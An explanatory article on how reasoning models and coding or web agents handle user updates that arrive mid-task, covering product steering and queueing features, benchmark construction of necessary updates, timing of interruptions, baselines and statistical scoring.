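# Changing the task while a language model is reasoning: how models take in updates that alter the correct answer

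## What a mid-reasoning update is

A mid-reasoning update is a message that changes a task while a language model is working on it. Suppose a user sets a programming problem in which a jury gives each band in a contest a whole-number score from 0 to y. The model works out that a band can receive y + 1 different scores and starts to write a program based on that count. Then the user sends another message saying that the scores run from 1 to y. A band can now receive only y different scores, so a program that relies on y + 1 will be wrong even if the rest of it is correct.

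*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) uses this correction as an example. The paper studies reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called the reasoning trace, before they answer. The task specification is all the information the model has about what to solve or do, including values, constraints and the form of the answer. An update changes the specification or adds to it. An update is necessary if it changes the correct answer, and a model that ignores a necessary update answers the old question.

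### Why old conclusions stay in view

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it takes the whole text so far, meaning the prompt and everything it has itself written, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Write $q$ for the prompt and $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ for the tokens of the trace. The model draws the next token $r_t$ from

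$$p(r_t \mid q, r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1}),$$

adds it to the end of the text and repeats the step. Once the trace is complete it produces the answer in the same way, so the answer depends on the prompt and on the whole trace.

This lets a model that counted the possible scores early in its trace use the count much later without deriving it again, but it also causes trouble when the task changes. If an update $u$ arrives when the model has written a fraction $X$ of its trace, the model continues from the prompt $q$, the trace up to that point and $u$. It can only add to the end of this text. It can write that its earlier count was wrong, but the line with y + 1 in it, and anything derived from that line, remain in the text from which the model computes every later token. The original prompt also remains, with the range given as 0 to y, so the model has two conflicting ranges to work from. Some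 models question the new range and carry on with the old one, a failure that Wu and colleagues call self-doubt.

The software around the model can delete or rewrite parts of the text before the model continues, but then somebody has to decide which parts the update made false. A developer also has to choose where the update goes. Chat models separate the user's messages from their own, and reasoning models typically keep the trace in a marked block inside their own message. The developer can place the update inside that block, or close the block and add a new user message. According to the project page for *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, some current models have no built-in way to reopen a reasoning block after such a message.

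### The fixed-task assumption

In most tests of reasoning models, the tester gives the model a problem, waits for the complete response and scores the answer. The problem doesn't change while the model is reasoning. Wu and colleagues call this the "frozen world" assumption. They also find it in the many methods researchers have proposed for making reasoning shorter and less compute-intensive.

Training often rests on the same assumption. *STEERSEARCH* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) looks at methods for training search agents, which are language models that use a search engine as a tool over many steps. Most of the openly published methods fix the user's goal at the start of each training run. One of them, Search-R1, teaches a model to alternate between reasoning and searching, but keeps the same question throughout. The model learns to use new evidence but gets no practice at switching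 to a different question.

The assumption does little harm when a model answers in seconds, since a user who spots a mistake can read the answer and send a follow-up. It is harder to defend for long runs. When Wu and colleagues ran OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS on A100 graphics processors, it averaged more than six minutes per problem on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. That is enough time for a user to reread the request and find an error. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, includes users who start with a wrong date, product or quantity and correct it while the agent is working.

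More careful prompting would prevent some of these corrections, but probably not all, because the work itself can reveal that the task needs to change. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on an agent for long research tasks, gives several examples. A source may show that the original premise is false, or a user may see from the agent's unfinished report that it is pursuing the wrong objective. In a shared codebase, the change may instead come from other people or agents editing the files while the model is reasoning about them.

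### What current products allow

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI added a way to interrupt ChatGPT during long-running queries without restarting or losing progress, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). This includes queries in deep research, a mode in which ChatGPT searches the web and writes a report. In OpenAI's example, a user researching bookshelves remembers that the wall is 72 inches wide and that they can't drill into it. The user clicks "update" and sends these facts as a message, and the model adjusts its approach. A redesign of deep research in February 2026 let users follow progress and change direction during a run. In March 2026, OpenAI extended the idea to ordinary reasoning. According to *Introducing GPT-5.4*, the model outlines its plan first for longer queries, and users can add instructions or redirect it while it is still responding.

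Since October 7, 2026, GPT-6 in ChatGPT can begin its answer while it is still thinking or using tools, and add findings later. A correction can therefore arrive after the user has read part of an answer to the original question.

Coding agents work in turns. A turn begins with a user's message and may contain many calls to the model, with tool calls in between to edit files or run tests. GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, the documentation for a toolkit that lets developers build on its Copilot agent, distinguishes two ways to deliver a message during a turn. Queueing holds the message until the turn is over. Steering puts it into the current turn, as when a user has asked for a login system based on sessions and then writes that it should use JWT tokens instead. Steering works as follows:

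- The software places the message in a waiting list.
- Before the next call to the model within the turn, it adds the message to the conversation as a new user message.
- If the agent has already committed to a tool call, that call finishes first.
- If the turn ends before any of this happens, the message moves to the queue for the next turn.

GitHub calls this mode "immediate", meaning that the message reaches the model at its next call. A model in the middle of a long stretch of reasoning finishes that stretch first. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues instead cut the reasoning trace and inserted the update at the cut. Comparing a product with published test results requires knowing which method each uses.

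The same choice between steering and queueing appears, with different defaults, in Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages*, Kiro's *Queue steering* and Amp's *Steer, Don't Queue*. GitHub's command-line tool for Copilot has no separate queue. A reply in the forum thread *Cursor's queued message doesn't work well with Codex models* describes the expected behavior for the code editor Cursor.

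| Product | What happens to a message sent during work | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Joins the same turn once the running tool calls finish | Ctrl+Enter sends it without waiting; Esc interrupts the turn |
| OpenAI's Codex CLI | Joins the current turn | Tab holds it for the next turn |
| GitHub's Copilot SDK | Waits for the next turn | "Immediate" mode adds it before the next model call |
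| GitHub's Copilot CLI | Joins the current task | None |
| Replit's Agent | Joins the active turn | Queue it, or stop the turn |
| Kiro | Joins the turn at the next safe point | Ctrl+S switches to queueing |
| Amp | Reaches the agent at the next opportunity | The user can still queue it |
| Cursor | If queued, waits until the turn ends | Cmd+Enter or Ctrl+Enter sends it at once |

In Claude Code, a correction typed while Claude is running tests arrives as soon as the tests finish. If Claude has no tool calls left and is only writing its response, the correction waits until the response is complete, unless the user presses Ctrl+Enter. Amp switched from queueing messages to steering so that its agent would act on feedback sooner. For users who find this too abrupt, Amp suggests starting a message with "When done, then" instead of "Now", whereas other products use a key to control the timing.

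Whether a model answers the corrected question is separate from how the update reaches it, and outsiders have had trouble testing this on commercial models. Wu and colleagues could not run their main experiments on closed models because the companies' programming interfaces did not let them stop a reasoning trace partway and insert text. They ran a rough substitute on GPT-5.4-Mini, which they do not regard as equivalent, and otherwise used models whose weights anyone can download.

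### Updates and requests for speed

A message sent during a run is an update only if it changes the task. The training data for *Apodex 1.1* includes updates such as corrections of fact and changes of priority, but also messages that leave the task unchanged, such as questions about progress, commands to pause and unrelated side questions. A request for a faster answer isn't an update either, because it reduces how much more reasoning the model may do without changing the correct answer. A test that mixes such requests with updates will measure two different abilities as if they were one.

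Wu and colleagues tested two interruptions of this kind. In a forced stop, the experimenter inserts a marker that closes the reasoning block, so the model has to start its answer. A stricter version also opens the required answer format, such as a block of code. In a request to hurry, the model receives an instruction such as "Please answer faster" and may go on reasoning. The typical failure after a forced stop is reasoning leakage, in which the model continues to reason inside the answer. On harder problems, early stops sometimes produced answers ten times as long as normal ones, and in the stricter version models continued reasoning in code comments. The typical failure after a request to hurry is panic, in which the model stops reasoning almost at once and guesses. The researchers counted a case as panic when the model closed its reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining context,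 and accuracy fell by up to 30% on hard tasks. When the request came 90% of the way through the trace, some models wrote more than they would have without it.

### Three responses to an update

When a real update arrives, the model and the software around it can respond in three ways. They can finish the original task before dealing with the change, continue from the current point with the update added to the text, or stop and start again from the corrected specification, which repeats some of the reasoning. Replit's controls match these options closely. Queue finishes the original task first, Steer continues with the update, and Stop lets the user send a new message without waiting for the old turn to end.

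Real systems also combine them. *Apodex 1.1* describes a system that opens a new "task contract" when a message materially changes the objective, the required deliverables or the conditions for accepting the work, but keeps whatever in its workspace is still valid. If a question doesn't change the task, the system replies briefly while the work continues. GitHub leaves the decision to the user or developer. It recommends steering for corrections and suggests that they consider aborting the turn when the direction changes significantly.

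## Writing an update that changes the correct answer

To find out whether a model has taken in an update, a tester needs a necessary update, one that changes the correct answer. Wu and colleagues state the requirement formally. Let $a^*(q)$ be the correct answer to the original query $q$, and $a^*(q,u)$ the correct answer after update $u$. The update is necessary if

$$a^*(q) \neq a^*(q,u).$$

In mathematics, checking that an update changes the correct answer usually means comparing two numbers, the old answer and the new one. In programming, many different programs can be correct, so the check has to use the tests. An update is necessary if a program that solves the old task fails at least one test for the new one.

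### Working backwards from a published problem

The obvious way to write such an update is to take a problem, change something and work out the new answer. Wu and colleagues go in the other direction, which saves them from working out any new answers. They take a published problem $p$, whose answer the benchmark already supplies, and alter it to get a different problem $p'$. Then they write an update $u$ that undoes the alterations, so that

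$$p' + u = p.$$

The model starts on $p'$ and receives $u$ partway through. From then on the correct answer is the published answer to $p$, and the tester scores the run against it.

The source problems come from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (harder competition problems), the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and LiveCodeBench. GPT-5 drafted the changes, with a separate prompt for each kind:

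- For mathematics, GPT-5 had to change at least four specifications, or as many as the problem had, and copy everything else character by character.
- For starter code, which is the code a solver has to build on, it had to make a small change, such as renaming a function, and write the correction.
- For program specifications, it had to make a minimal change that altered the answer but left the solving algorithm the same, and again write the correction.

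Before changing a programming problem, GPT-5 split it into main instructions, additional instructions and test cases. The model under test started with only the general description and the starter code. The researchers reviewed every draft, accepted over 80% unchanged and rewrote the poor ones by hand.

One GSM8K item is about students taking turns in an escape room. In the altered version, the top 12 students from each of grades 5 through 8 take part, 6 at a time, and every group uses its full 45 minutes. That makes 48 students in 8 groups, so the answer is 360 minutes. The update changes the grades to 4 through 7, the number per grade to 10 and the group size to 8. Now there are 40 students in 5 groups, so the answer is 225 minutes.

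A MATH-500 problem describes a triangle with two sides of 10 units and a third side of prime length, and asks for the smallest possible perimeter. The smallest prime is 2, so the answer is 22. The update shortens the equal sides to 8, allows any whole number for the third side, and asks for the largest perimeter. The third side must be shorter than the other two together, so it can be at most 15, and the answer becomes 31.

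### Updates that bundle several changes

Both of these updates make several changes in one message, and the definition applies only to the message as a whole. A model might take in some of the changes and miss others. For the escape room, this would lead to the following answers:

| Part of the update the model uses | Students | Groups | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 8 | 360 |
| Only the new grades | 48 | 8 | 360 |
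| Only 10 students per grade | 40 | 7 | 315 |
| Only 8 students at a time | 48 | 6 | 270 |
| All of it | 40 | 5 | 225 |

Changing the grades doesn't affect the answer, because grades 4 to 7 and grades 5 to 8 are both four grades. Removing the parents who helped to set up the room in the altered version doesn't affect it either. So only two of the update's four changes matter. Missing each of these produces a different wrong answer, so a tester who sees 315 can tell that the model probably kept the old group size.

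The triangle is a better item in this respect because every change affects the answer. A model that keeps the old side length but makes the other changes gets 39. If it keeps the prime-number condition, it gets 29, and if it keeps looking for the smallest perimeter, it gets 17.

A tester can check any bundled update this way, leaving out one change at a time and working out the answer again. *When Users Change Their Mind* applies the same rule to whole messages. When a user sends an agent several updates in one run, leaving out any one of them must change the correct answer.

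### Altered problems that go wrong

The scoring doesn't use the answer to $p'$, so it's easy to use a pair without solving $p'$. An AIME problem about coins illustrates the risk. In the original, Silas makes N cents from 1-cent, 10-cent and 25-cent coins, always taking the largest coin that still fits. The solver counts the values of N from 1 to 1000 for which no other collection uses fewer coins. The answer is 610.

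The altered version adds a 50-cent coin to the supply, but its description of the other collections lists a 20-cent coin that appears nowhere else in the problem. As written, this version has the answer 910. The update is an instruction to remove the 50-cent coin from both places, so the 20 is presumably a typo for 50. With the typo corrected, the answer is 610, the same as in the original problem.

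For example, to make 55 cents with the original coins, Silas takes two 25-cent coins and five 1-cent coins. That is seven coins, but one 25-cent coin and three 10-cent coins would be enough. If he also has 50-cent coins, he takes one of those and five 1-cent coins, which is six coins, still more than four. His method fails for exactly the same amounts with or without the 50-cent coin, so the update as intended is unnecessary. It counts as necessary only because of the slip. The update also changes the name Alex back to Silas, which can't affect the answer.

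The prompts have similar problems. All three worked examples in the mathematics prompt turn a sound problem into a faulty one:

- An airline problem now has 16.5 flights a day to France.
- A hyperbola has its two foci on a slanted line, but the problem keeps an equation that requires a horizontal one.
- Two points inside a right triangle are 28 units apart, although its longest side is 19.

A model may detect a contradiction like this before the update arrives. The update then corrects a fault the model has already found, instead of overturning a solution that seemed fine. The contradiction may also affect how long the model reasons. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which questions with a missing premise made reasoning models write two to four times as many tokens.

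Corrections can be wrong too. In one example from the starter-code prompt, GPT-5 receives a correction to use a parameter order that the altered code already has. A model that followed it would change nothing and fail. Solving $p'$ and checking that applying $u$ to $p'$ gives $p$ would together catch all of these faults.

### Necessary and helpful updates

The programming set also contains helpful updates, which supply test cases the model can use to check its program. These updates don't change which programs are correct, so a model can still succeed without using them. A tester should therefore score them separately from necessary updates.

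A single update can both change a condition of the problem and add information. In the problem "Separated Lunch", a company splits its departments into two groups that eat at different times, and the program has to make the larger group as small as possible. In the altered version, an executive always eats with Group B. The update removes the executive and supplies the input format, the limits on the input and three sample cases.

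The executive changes the answer only when the best split is exactly even. If the best split is uneven, the smaller group can be Group B, and the extra person leaves the maximum unchanged. A program for the altered task therefore produces the right output for the first and third samples and fails only on the second, which has two departments of one person each. The update is necessary only because the tests include an even split.

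The extra material also makes failures harder to interpret. A model that never receives the message lacks the input format, so its program might fail for that reason alone. A model that does receive it could infer from the second sample that the executive has gone, without taking in the correction itself. A cleaner version would put the input format in the original prompt and leave only the correction for the update.

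### Withholding the update

The most direct way to check a set of updates is to give the model $p'$, never send $u$, and score its answer against the answer to $p$. Accuracy should be about zero. If it is clearly above zero, some of the updates may be unnecessary, or the model may be reaching the new answers in some other way. The same run later serves as the no-update baseline for scoring.

A model can also get the right answer without using the update by guessing, which works about half the time on yes/no questions. An update that changes the correct answer to a yes/no question also always reverses it, so a model could pass the test by flipping its earlier conclusion whenever a message arrives, without reconsidering anything. Questions with many possible answers avoid this. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

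Wu and colleagues ran this check on their mathematics problems, though mainly because they worried that models had memorised the published problems and would give the answer to $p$ whatever the prompt said. When the open-weight models received only $p'$, they almost never gave the answer to $p$, which suggests that they were solving the altered problem.

### Recognising the published problem

This check doesn't show the models the update $u$. Once $u$ arrives, the text contains all the conditions of a published problem, so a model might recognise the problem and recall its answer instead of revising its work. The check can't rule this out.

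A model can sometimes recall an answer from only part of a problem. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2%. If models in an interruption test recall answers like this, the test will overstate how well they take in updates.

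It's unclear how much this matters for the interruption results. The updates mostly restate the original conditions in new words, and the main experiments used Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Magistral, not Qwen2.5. Some evidence also suggests that completion tests exaggerate memorisation. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, ran them on seven models and found that a model can often complete a problem because the ending is predictable, especially when only a few words remain. Anand then counted only the completions that models from other families generally couldn't match. When the prompt contained the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced such completions for 11.4% of MATH-500, but two small Qwen3 models did so for only 0.6% and 1.4%.

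This criticism probably doesn't apply to the 54.6% figure, because it counts exact matches. At 60%, exact matching gave no false positives on the recent AIME problems that Anand used as a control. But a low score is only weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised a problem. Two models that DeepSeek fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math recalled almost nothing in the same test. They may have lost the ability to recite the problems but still benefit from having seen them.

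A tester can avoid most of this uncertainty by making the final problem new. *Reasoning or Memorization?* includes a generator that builds arithmetic expressions of any length from random numbers and operations. A tester could use a similar generator to create a problem, change one number partway through the run and compute both answers automatically. Neither answer would be on the web. But arithmetic expressions are much less varied than the word problems and competition questions in the interruption set.

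### How much earlier reasoning a change undoes

The definition of a necessary update doesn't account for how much work the model has to redo. In one programming item, the starter code calls a function `maxGoodNumbers` and the update changes the name to `maxGoodNumber`. The update is necessary because the judging software can't call the program under the wrong name. But the model only has to delete one letter, and all its reasoning still holds. The same message also cuts the input from four numbers to three, which may require no change to the code, because a program that tries every order of the numbers works for either length.

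Changing a premise can be far more expensive. One AIME item involves a regular octagon whose corners are randomly red or blue. The solver has to find the probability that some movement of the octagon puts every blue corner where a red one was, and write it as a fraction m/n. The update makes three changes, which reach back to different depths:

- The model must report m + n instead of m − n. This affects only the last step.
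- Each corner is blue with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. The model has to recalculate the probability of each colouring, but any list it has made of the colourings that work is still correct.
- Only rotations count, where the altered version also allowed reflections. Some colourings no longer work, so the list itself is wrong.

This makes comparing results across subjects risky. GPT-5 had to keep the algorithm the same when updating program specifications, while the mathematics prompt required at least four changes and had no such limit. If a model handles updates better in one subject than in the other, part of the reason may be that its updates undo less of the model's work.

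A tester can study this separately with the $p' + u$ construction, because updates can turn several altered problems back into the same original. For the triangle, one version could differ only in the side length and another only in asking for the smallest perimeter. The final answer would be 31 for both, so any difference in accuracy would be easier to attribute to the kind of change.

### Additions, revisions, retractions and overrides

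Benchmarks for web agents classify updates by how they change the user's request. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, an addition supplies something missing from the request. For example, a user asks for walking and driving times to a university, then later gives the starting point. A revision corrects a mistake, and a retraction drops a condition the user no longer wants.

*DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses slightly different categories and illustrates them with a request for a daytime flight from New York to Los Angeles. An additive revision adds a requirement, such as nonstop flights only. An unconditional override replaces a requirement, as when the user decides on an overnight flight instead. A conditional override replaces a requirement only if some fact is true. For example, the user may accept an overnight flight if daytime flights cost more than $150 extra.

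| Effect on the request | *When Users Change Their Mind* | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a condition | Addition | Additive revision |
| Replaces a condition | Revision | Unconditional override |
| Removes a condition | Retraction | No separate type |
| Replaces a condition if a fact holds | No separate type | Conditional override |

Some of these types are more likely than others to produce a necessary update. If the cheapest flight is already nonstop, adding "nonstop only" to a request for the cheapest flight changes nothing. Retracting a requirement may not change the answer either, since a result that satisfies a strict request will often satisfy a looser one. A conditional override is necessary only if its condition holds. If daytime flights cost just $50 more, the original preference stands, and an agent that never read the message will still do the right thing. A test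 should therefore include cases where the condition holds and cases where it doesn't, and report them separately.

Zhang and colleagues also allow an override to change preferences, such as color, price range or rating, but not the core of the task, such as the product category or the destination. An agent may have to choose a different flight, but it never has to switch from flights to hotels.

An override changes the source task's goal, so the benchmark can't reuse a published answer. Instead, a language model judges whether the agent's response and the pages it visited satisfy each condition. Every condition is tied to the message that introduced or changed it, so a tester can see which update the agent missed. This is more informative than checking against a single correct answer, but it depends on the judge being right.

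### Enforcing necessity in agent benchmarks

For *When Users Change Their Mind*, researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite existing web tasks as an initial request followed by later messages. They instructed it to make sure the request and messages together meant the same as the original task, every message was essential, and the user sounded natural. They then reviewed the results by hand.

That didn't make every update necessary. When the researchers withheld the update, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 still met the final goal in 4 of 165 revision tasks, 22 of 165 addition tasks and 50 of 165 retraction tasks. For retractions in particular, succeeding with the update is weak evidence that the agent used it.

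Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, run code to check that a model needs the correction to succeed. They wrote 24 new tasks for agents, such as booking travel, matching invoices to deliveries and repairing software, each with a program that scores the final result. They designed every correction so that a solution based on the old information fails. To confirm this, they wrote a script for each task that completes it using the old information, and checked that the scoring program rejected the result. The tasks weren't public before the experiment, which reduces the risk that a model recalls the answer.

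A script like this can expose an unnecessary correction before anyone runs a model. But it covers only one outdated solution, and many of these tasks accept several valid results. If a trip has three acceptable itineraries, an agent working from the old dates might happen to book one of them. Running real agents without the update would catch some of these cases, because different agents will make different choices.

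## Choosing the moment of the update and scoring the result

After checking the updates, a tester has to decide when to send each one. Sending it after a fixed number of seconds would make the results depend on the hardware and on how busy the server is. Wu and colleagues therefore measure time by the amount of text the model has written.

### The replay procedure

A tester can't cut a reasoning trace at its halfway point without knowing how long the whole trace will be. The procedure therefore begins with an uninterrupted run:

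1. Give the model the altered problem $p'$, let it finish, and record its reasoning trace of $T$ tokens.
2. Keep the first $XT$ tokens, rounded down, where the update position $X$ is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Discard the rest.
3. Insert the update $u$ at the cut.
4. Let the model continue from $p'$, the kept tokens and $u$ until it gives a new answer $a'$.

If the trace has 10,000 tokens, the cuts fall after 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 7,000 and 9,000 tokens. All five continuations start from the same trace, so differences between them can't come from the model choosing a different approach at the outset.

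$X$ is a share of the trace's length and is a poor measure of the model's progress. A model might reach an answer 40% of the way through and spend the rest of the trace checking it. A cut at 0.5 would then test whether the model gives up a finished answer, while the same cut on another problem might interrupt the first calculation. In a real conversation, nobody knows $X$ when the user sends the message, because the rest of the trace doesn't exist yet.

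For web agents, *When Users Change Their Mind* replays actions instead of tokens. The software runs the initial request to the end and counts the actions. It then replays the first part of them, 60% by default, adds the user's message and lets the agent continue. This restores the state of the website as well as the text, so the site must behave the same way each time. The benchmark uses copies of websites that researchers can host themselves.

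Setting the time of an update as a percentage of a run is imprecise when the run has few actions. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents requests with one piece of information missing and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. They rounded down to a whole number of actions, with a minimum of one, so on a task with six expected actions, 10% and 30% both fell after the first action. Some of their coding tasks had an expected length of one action, so all five positions were the same.

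### Accuracy and length after the update

Wu and colleagues score two things. Accuracy after the update is the probability that the new answer is correct for the updated task:

$$A_u(X) = \Pr[a' = a^*(p',u) \mid X, u].$$

Testers measure accuracy at position $X$ as the share of runs cut at $X$ that end in the updated answer. If a tester cuts 200 runs at 0.7 and 130 of them end in the updated answer, accuracy at 0.7 is 65%.

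Length after the update counts the tokens the model writes from the cut onwards, in its remaining reasoning $r'$ and its answer:

$$L_u(X) = |r'| + |a'|.$$

Suppose the original run had 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, and the tester cuts the reasoning at 0.3, after 3,000 tokens. Without the update, the model would have written 7,500 more tokens. With the update, it writes 9,000 more tokens of reasoning and a 600-token answer, 9,600 tokens in all. Adding the 3,000 tokens before the cut gives 12,600, or 1.2 times the original run's 10,500.

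Output length is hard to interpret without accuracy. A model that ignores the update and finishes the original task also writes about 7,500 tokens, so it looks more efficient than one that redoes its work.

For agents, length can be measured as the number of actions after the update. *When Users Change Their Mind* reports the share of tasks an agent completes within $k$ actions of receiving the update. If an agent needs 3, 6 and 12 actions on three tasks and fails a fourth, its success rate is 25% at $k = 5$, 50% at $k = 10$ and 75% at $k = 12$. If a test instead limits the number of actions in the whole run, an agent that receives a late update may fail only because it runs out of actions. With a limit of 30, an agent that receives a correction after 24 actions has only six left.

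### Ways to fix the moment

Relative position is only one way to decide when an update arrives. Each alternative keeps something different the same across runs.

| Moment of the update | Same in every run | Can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Relative position | Share of the run completed | Stage of the task, amount of work done |
| Absolute length | Number of tokens or actions so far | Stage of the task, share of the run completed |
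| Paragraph boundary | The model has just finished a paragraph | Stage of the task, amount of work done |
| First use of the affected information | The agent has just begun to use what will change | Amount of other work done |
| Required stage of the task | Part of the task completed | Number of steps taken to get there |

Choosing the update point by absolute length is simple but confounds timing with difficulty. A cut after 5,000 tokens comes near the end of an easy problem but near the start of a hard one, and a model that finishes in 4,000 tokens never receives the update. To limit this, Wu and colleagues sorted their AIME runs into eight groups by full trace length and compared cuts at different absolute lengths within each group. In every group, models recovered less well from later updates. This adds little to the main analysis because it uses the same runs, and among traces of similar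 length, a cut that is later in absolute terms is also later in relative terms.

A cut at an exact percentage can split a sentence, which might confuse the model for reasons unrelated to the task. The researchers checked this for Qwen3-8B on the mathematics problems by moving the cut to the nearest paragraph boundary, and found the same trends. Paragraph boundaries can still make sense for testers who want to imitate a product that delivers messages only between steps.

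In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu and colleagues attach the correction to the result of the agent's first action that uses the affected information, such as opening a document or searching for a train. In most tasks, the agent hasn't committed to anything by then, so the test measures whether it notices the correction and works from the new information. The software tasks are the only ones that send the correction after the agent has changed a file, so the agent has to revise work already under way.

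This method depends on the agent reaching the trigger. In 31 of 360 runs it never did, and 23 of those runs came from two weak models. Zhu and colleagues still count these runs in the results. Leaving them out would score each model on a different set of tasks, and a model that often gets stuck early would be scored only on the tasks where it reached the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues tie each update to a milestone, a stage that every successful run must pass. In their flight example, the user asks for nonstop flights only after the agent has completed its first search for daytime flights and seen the results. The milestone depends on what the user has asked for so far, not on the coming update. If an agent tries to finish while updates are waiting, the software stops it and delivers the next one.

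A language model decides when the agent has reached a milestone, and it can be wrong. Two people checked 30 of these decisions. One judged 90% to be on time and the other 77%, and they agreed on 25 of the 30. In most of the errors they reported, the model triggered one step after the agent had reached the milestone. Milestones are also harder to define when successful runs have little in common. For a reasoning trace, a tester could use the point where the model first states an answer to the altered problem as the milestone.

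### One percentage, different stages

Zhang and colleagues also measured where their milestones would fall on a percentage scale. For each task and agent, they divided the step at which the first update arrived by the length of a run with only the initial request, and capped the result at 100%. The average was 56.8%, close to the 60% that *When Users Change Their Mind* uses by default. But the standard deviation was 28.5 percentage points, so an update at 60% would often arrive well before or after the milestone.

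Agents also differed in how far into their runs they reached the milestone on the same task. The median gap between the earliest and latest agents was 36.4 points. The gap exceeded 20 points on 70% of tasks and 40 points on 46.7%.

Suppose agent A completes the flight search 30% of the way through its run and agent B at 66%, a gap of about the median size. If both receive "nonstop only" at 50%, B can add the condition to a search it hasn't finished. A may already have chosen a flight with a stop and have to go back. B may then succeed more often because its task was easier at that moment, even if it is no better than A at handling updates.

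A comparison of models at one fixed percentage therefore reflects both how well each model takes in the update and how much work the update undoes. Testing several positions helps, because if a model does better at all of them, its lead is less likely to be due to timing. Comparing each model with its own baselines also helps, but milestones are better for ranking models directly.

The 36.4 points probably overstate the lasting differences between agents, because the update step and the run length come from separate runs, and an agent may take a longer route on one attempt than on the next. The analysis also covers only a subset of the web tasks. Reasoning models may differ in a similar way, since some spend more of their trace checking than others, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

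### Two baselines

If a model scores 50% after an update, the late correction may have caused the failures, or the task may be hard. A tester needs two other runs to tell these apart. The no-update baseline withholds the update, which shows how much the update matters. The full-information baseline gives the model the final task specification from the start, which shows how well it does when nothing changes.

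The following numbers are invented:

| Run | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 10% | 10% |
| Update at $X = 0.6$ | 50% | 50% |
| Full information from the start | 80% | 52% |

The third row shows that A loses 30 points because the information came late, while B loses only two. This difference isn't visible in the first two rows, where the interruption seems to help both models equally, raising accuracy by 40 points. Changing how the model handles updates could improve A but would do almost nothing for B, which fails mainly because it can't do the task.

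A tester can express this as the share of the possible gain that the model achieves:

$$\frac{A_u(X) - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}.$$

This gives 40/70, or 57%, for A and 40/42, or 95%, for B.

*When Users Change Their Mind* compares its results only with a no-update baseline. One of its experiments splits the necessary changes across three messages. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds on 5% of tasks when it receives none of them and 42% when it receives all three, and the paper concludes that additional updates generally improve success. This improvement shows that an agent does better when it knows what the user wants. No agent received the complete request at the start, so the experiment can't show how much the interruptions lowered success.

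Gulati and colleagues ran both baselines alongside their five update positions. They counted a combination of task and model as a success if at least one of three runs succeeded. On short tool-use tasks where the user hadn't named the data source, the success rate was 57% with full information and 33% with no update. Supplying the source after 10% of the expected actions gave a rate of 46%, while supplying it after 90% gave 25%, which is worse than never supplying it. The gap between 25% and 33% is only about two of the 28 combinations, so it is weak evidence that a late message does harm.

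On tasks in the same set that were missing a rule or limit, the success rate was 12% in both baselines. Knowing the rule or limit made no difference, so comparing results at different positions can't show the effect of timing. Running the two baselines first would let a tester drop such tasks before doing the other runs.

The full-information baseline isn't a strict upper limit. Zhang and colleagues gave five agents the same 30 tasks twice, once with all the requirements at the start and once with some added during the run. In 48 of the 150 pairs of runs, the agent scored higher when the requirements came gradually. It scored lower in 42 and the same in 60. Some agents may do better when they start with a simple request and narrow it down, although many of these differences could also be due to chance.

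For updates of the form $p' + u = p$, the full-information run can give the model $p'$ and $u$ together in the first prompt instead of the published problem $p$. A model that has memorised $p$ may recognise its exact wording more easily than $p'$ followed by a correction, so using $p$ as the baseline would make late delivery look more harmful than it is. Giving $p'$ and $u$ together avoids this, and also separates the difficulty of combining a problem with a correction from the difficulty of receiving the correction late.

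### Repeated trials and confidence intervals

Language models choose tokens partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. Wu and colleagues ran each AIME problem 16 times because the set is small, and ran the other sets once. They report 95% confidence intervals from bootstrapping, which measures how much the average varies across many random samples drawn from the results, with repeats allowed.

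The two AIME years contain 60 problems. With one run per problem and accuracy near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is about 13 percentage points either way. For the 500 problems in MATH-500, it is about four points. Running each problem sixteen times reduces the effect of luck on each one, but the sample still has only 60 different problems. If the aim is to predict results on new problems, the bootstrap should resample problems and keep all the runs of each one together. To compare two update positions, a tester should first take the difference in accuracy on each problem, so that differences in difficulty cancel out.

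Single runs are especially risky when the result is a change from success to failure. Zhu and colleagues ran each of 15 models once per task with full information and once with a correction. Of the 360 pairs of runs, 52 went from success to failure and 20 from failure to success. Even without a correction, an agent that completes a task half the time would go from success to failure in a quarter of pairs and from failure to success in another quarter. The evidence for harm is therefore the imbalance between 52 and 20, which is less certain than it would be with 360 independent pairs because all 15 models faced the same 24 tasks.

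Fixing the random seed doesn't fully solve this. In the same study, eleven runs were accidentally repeated with the same seeds. The three pairs run on the same machine matched token for token. All eight pairs run on machines with different graphics drivers diverged, and in five of them the score or the delivery of the correction differed.

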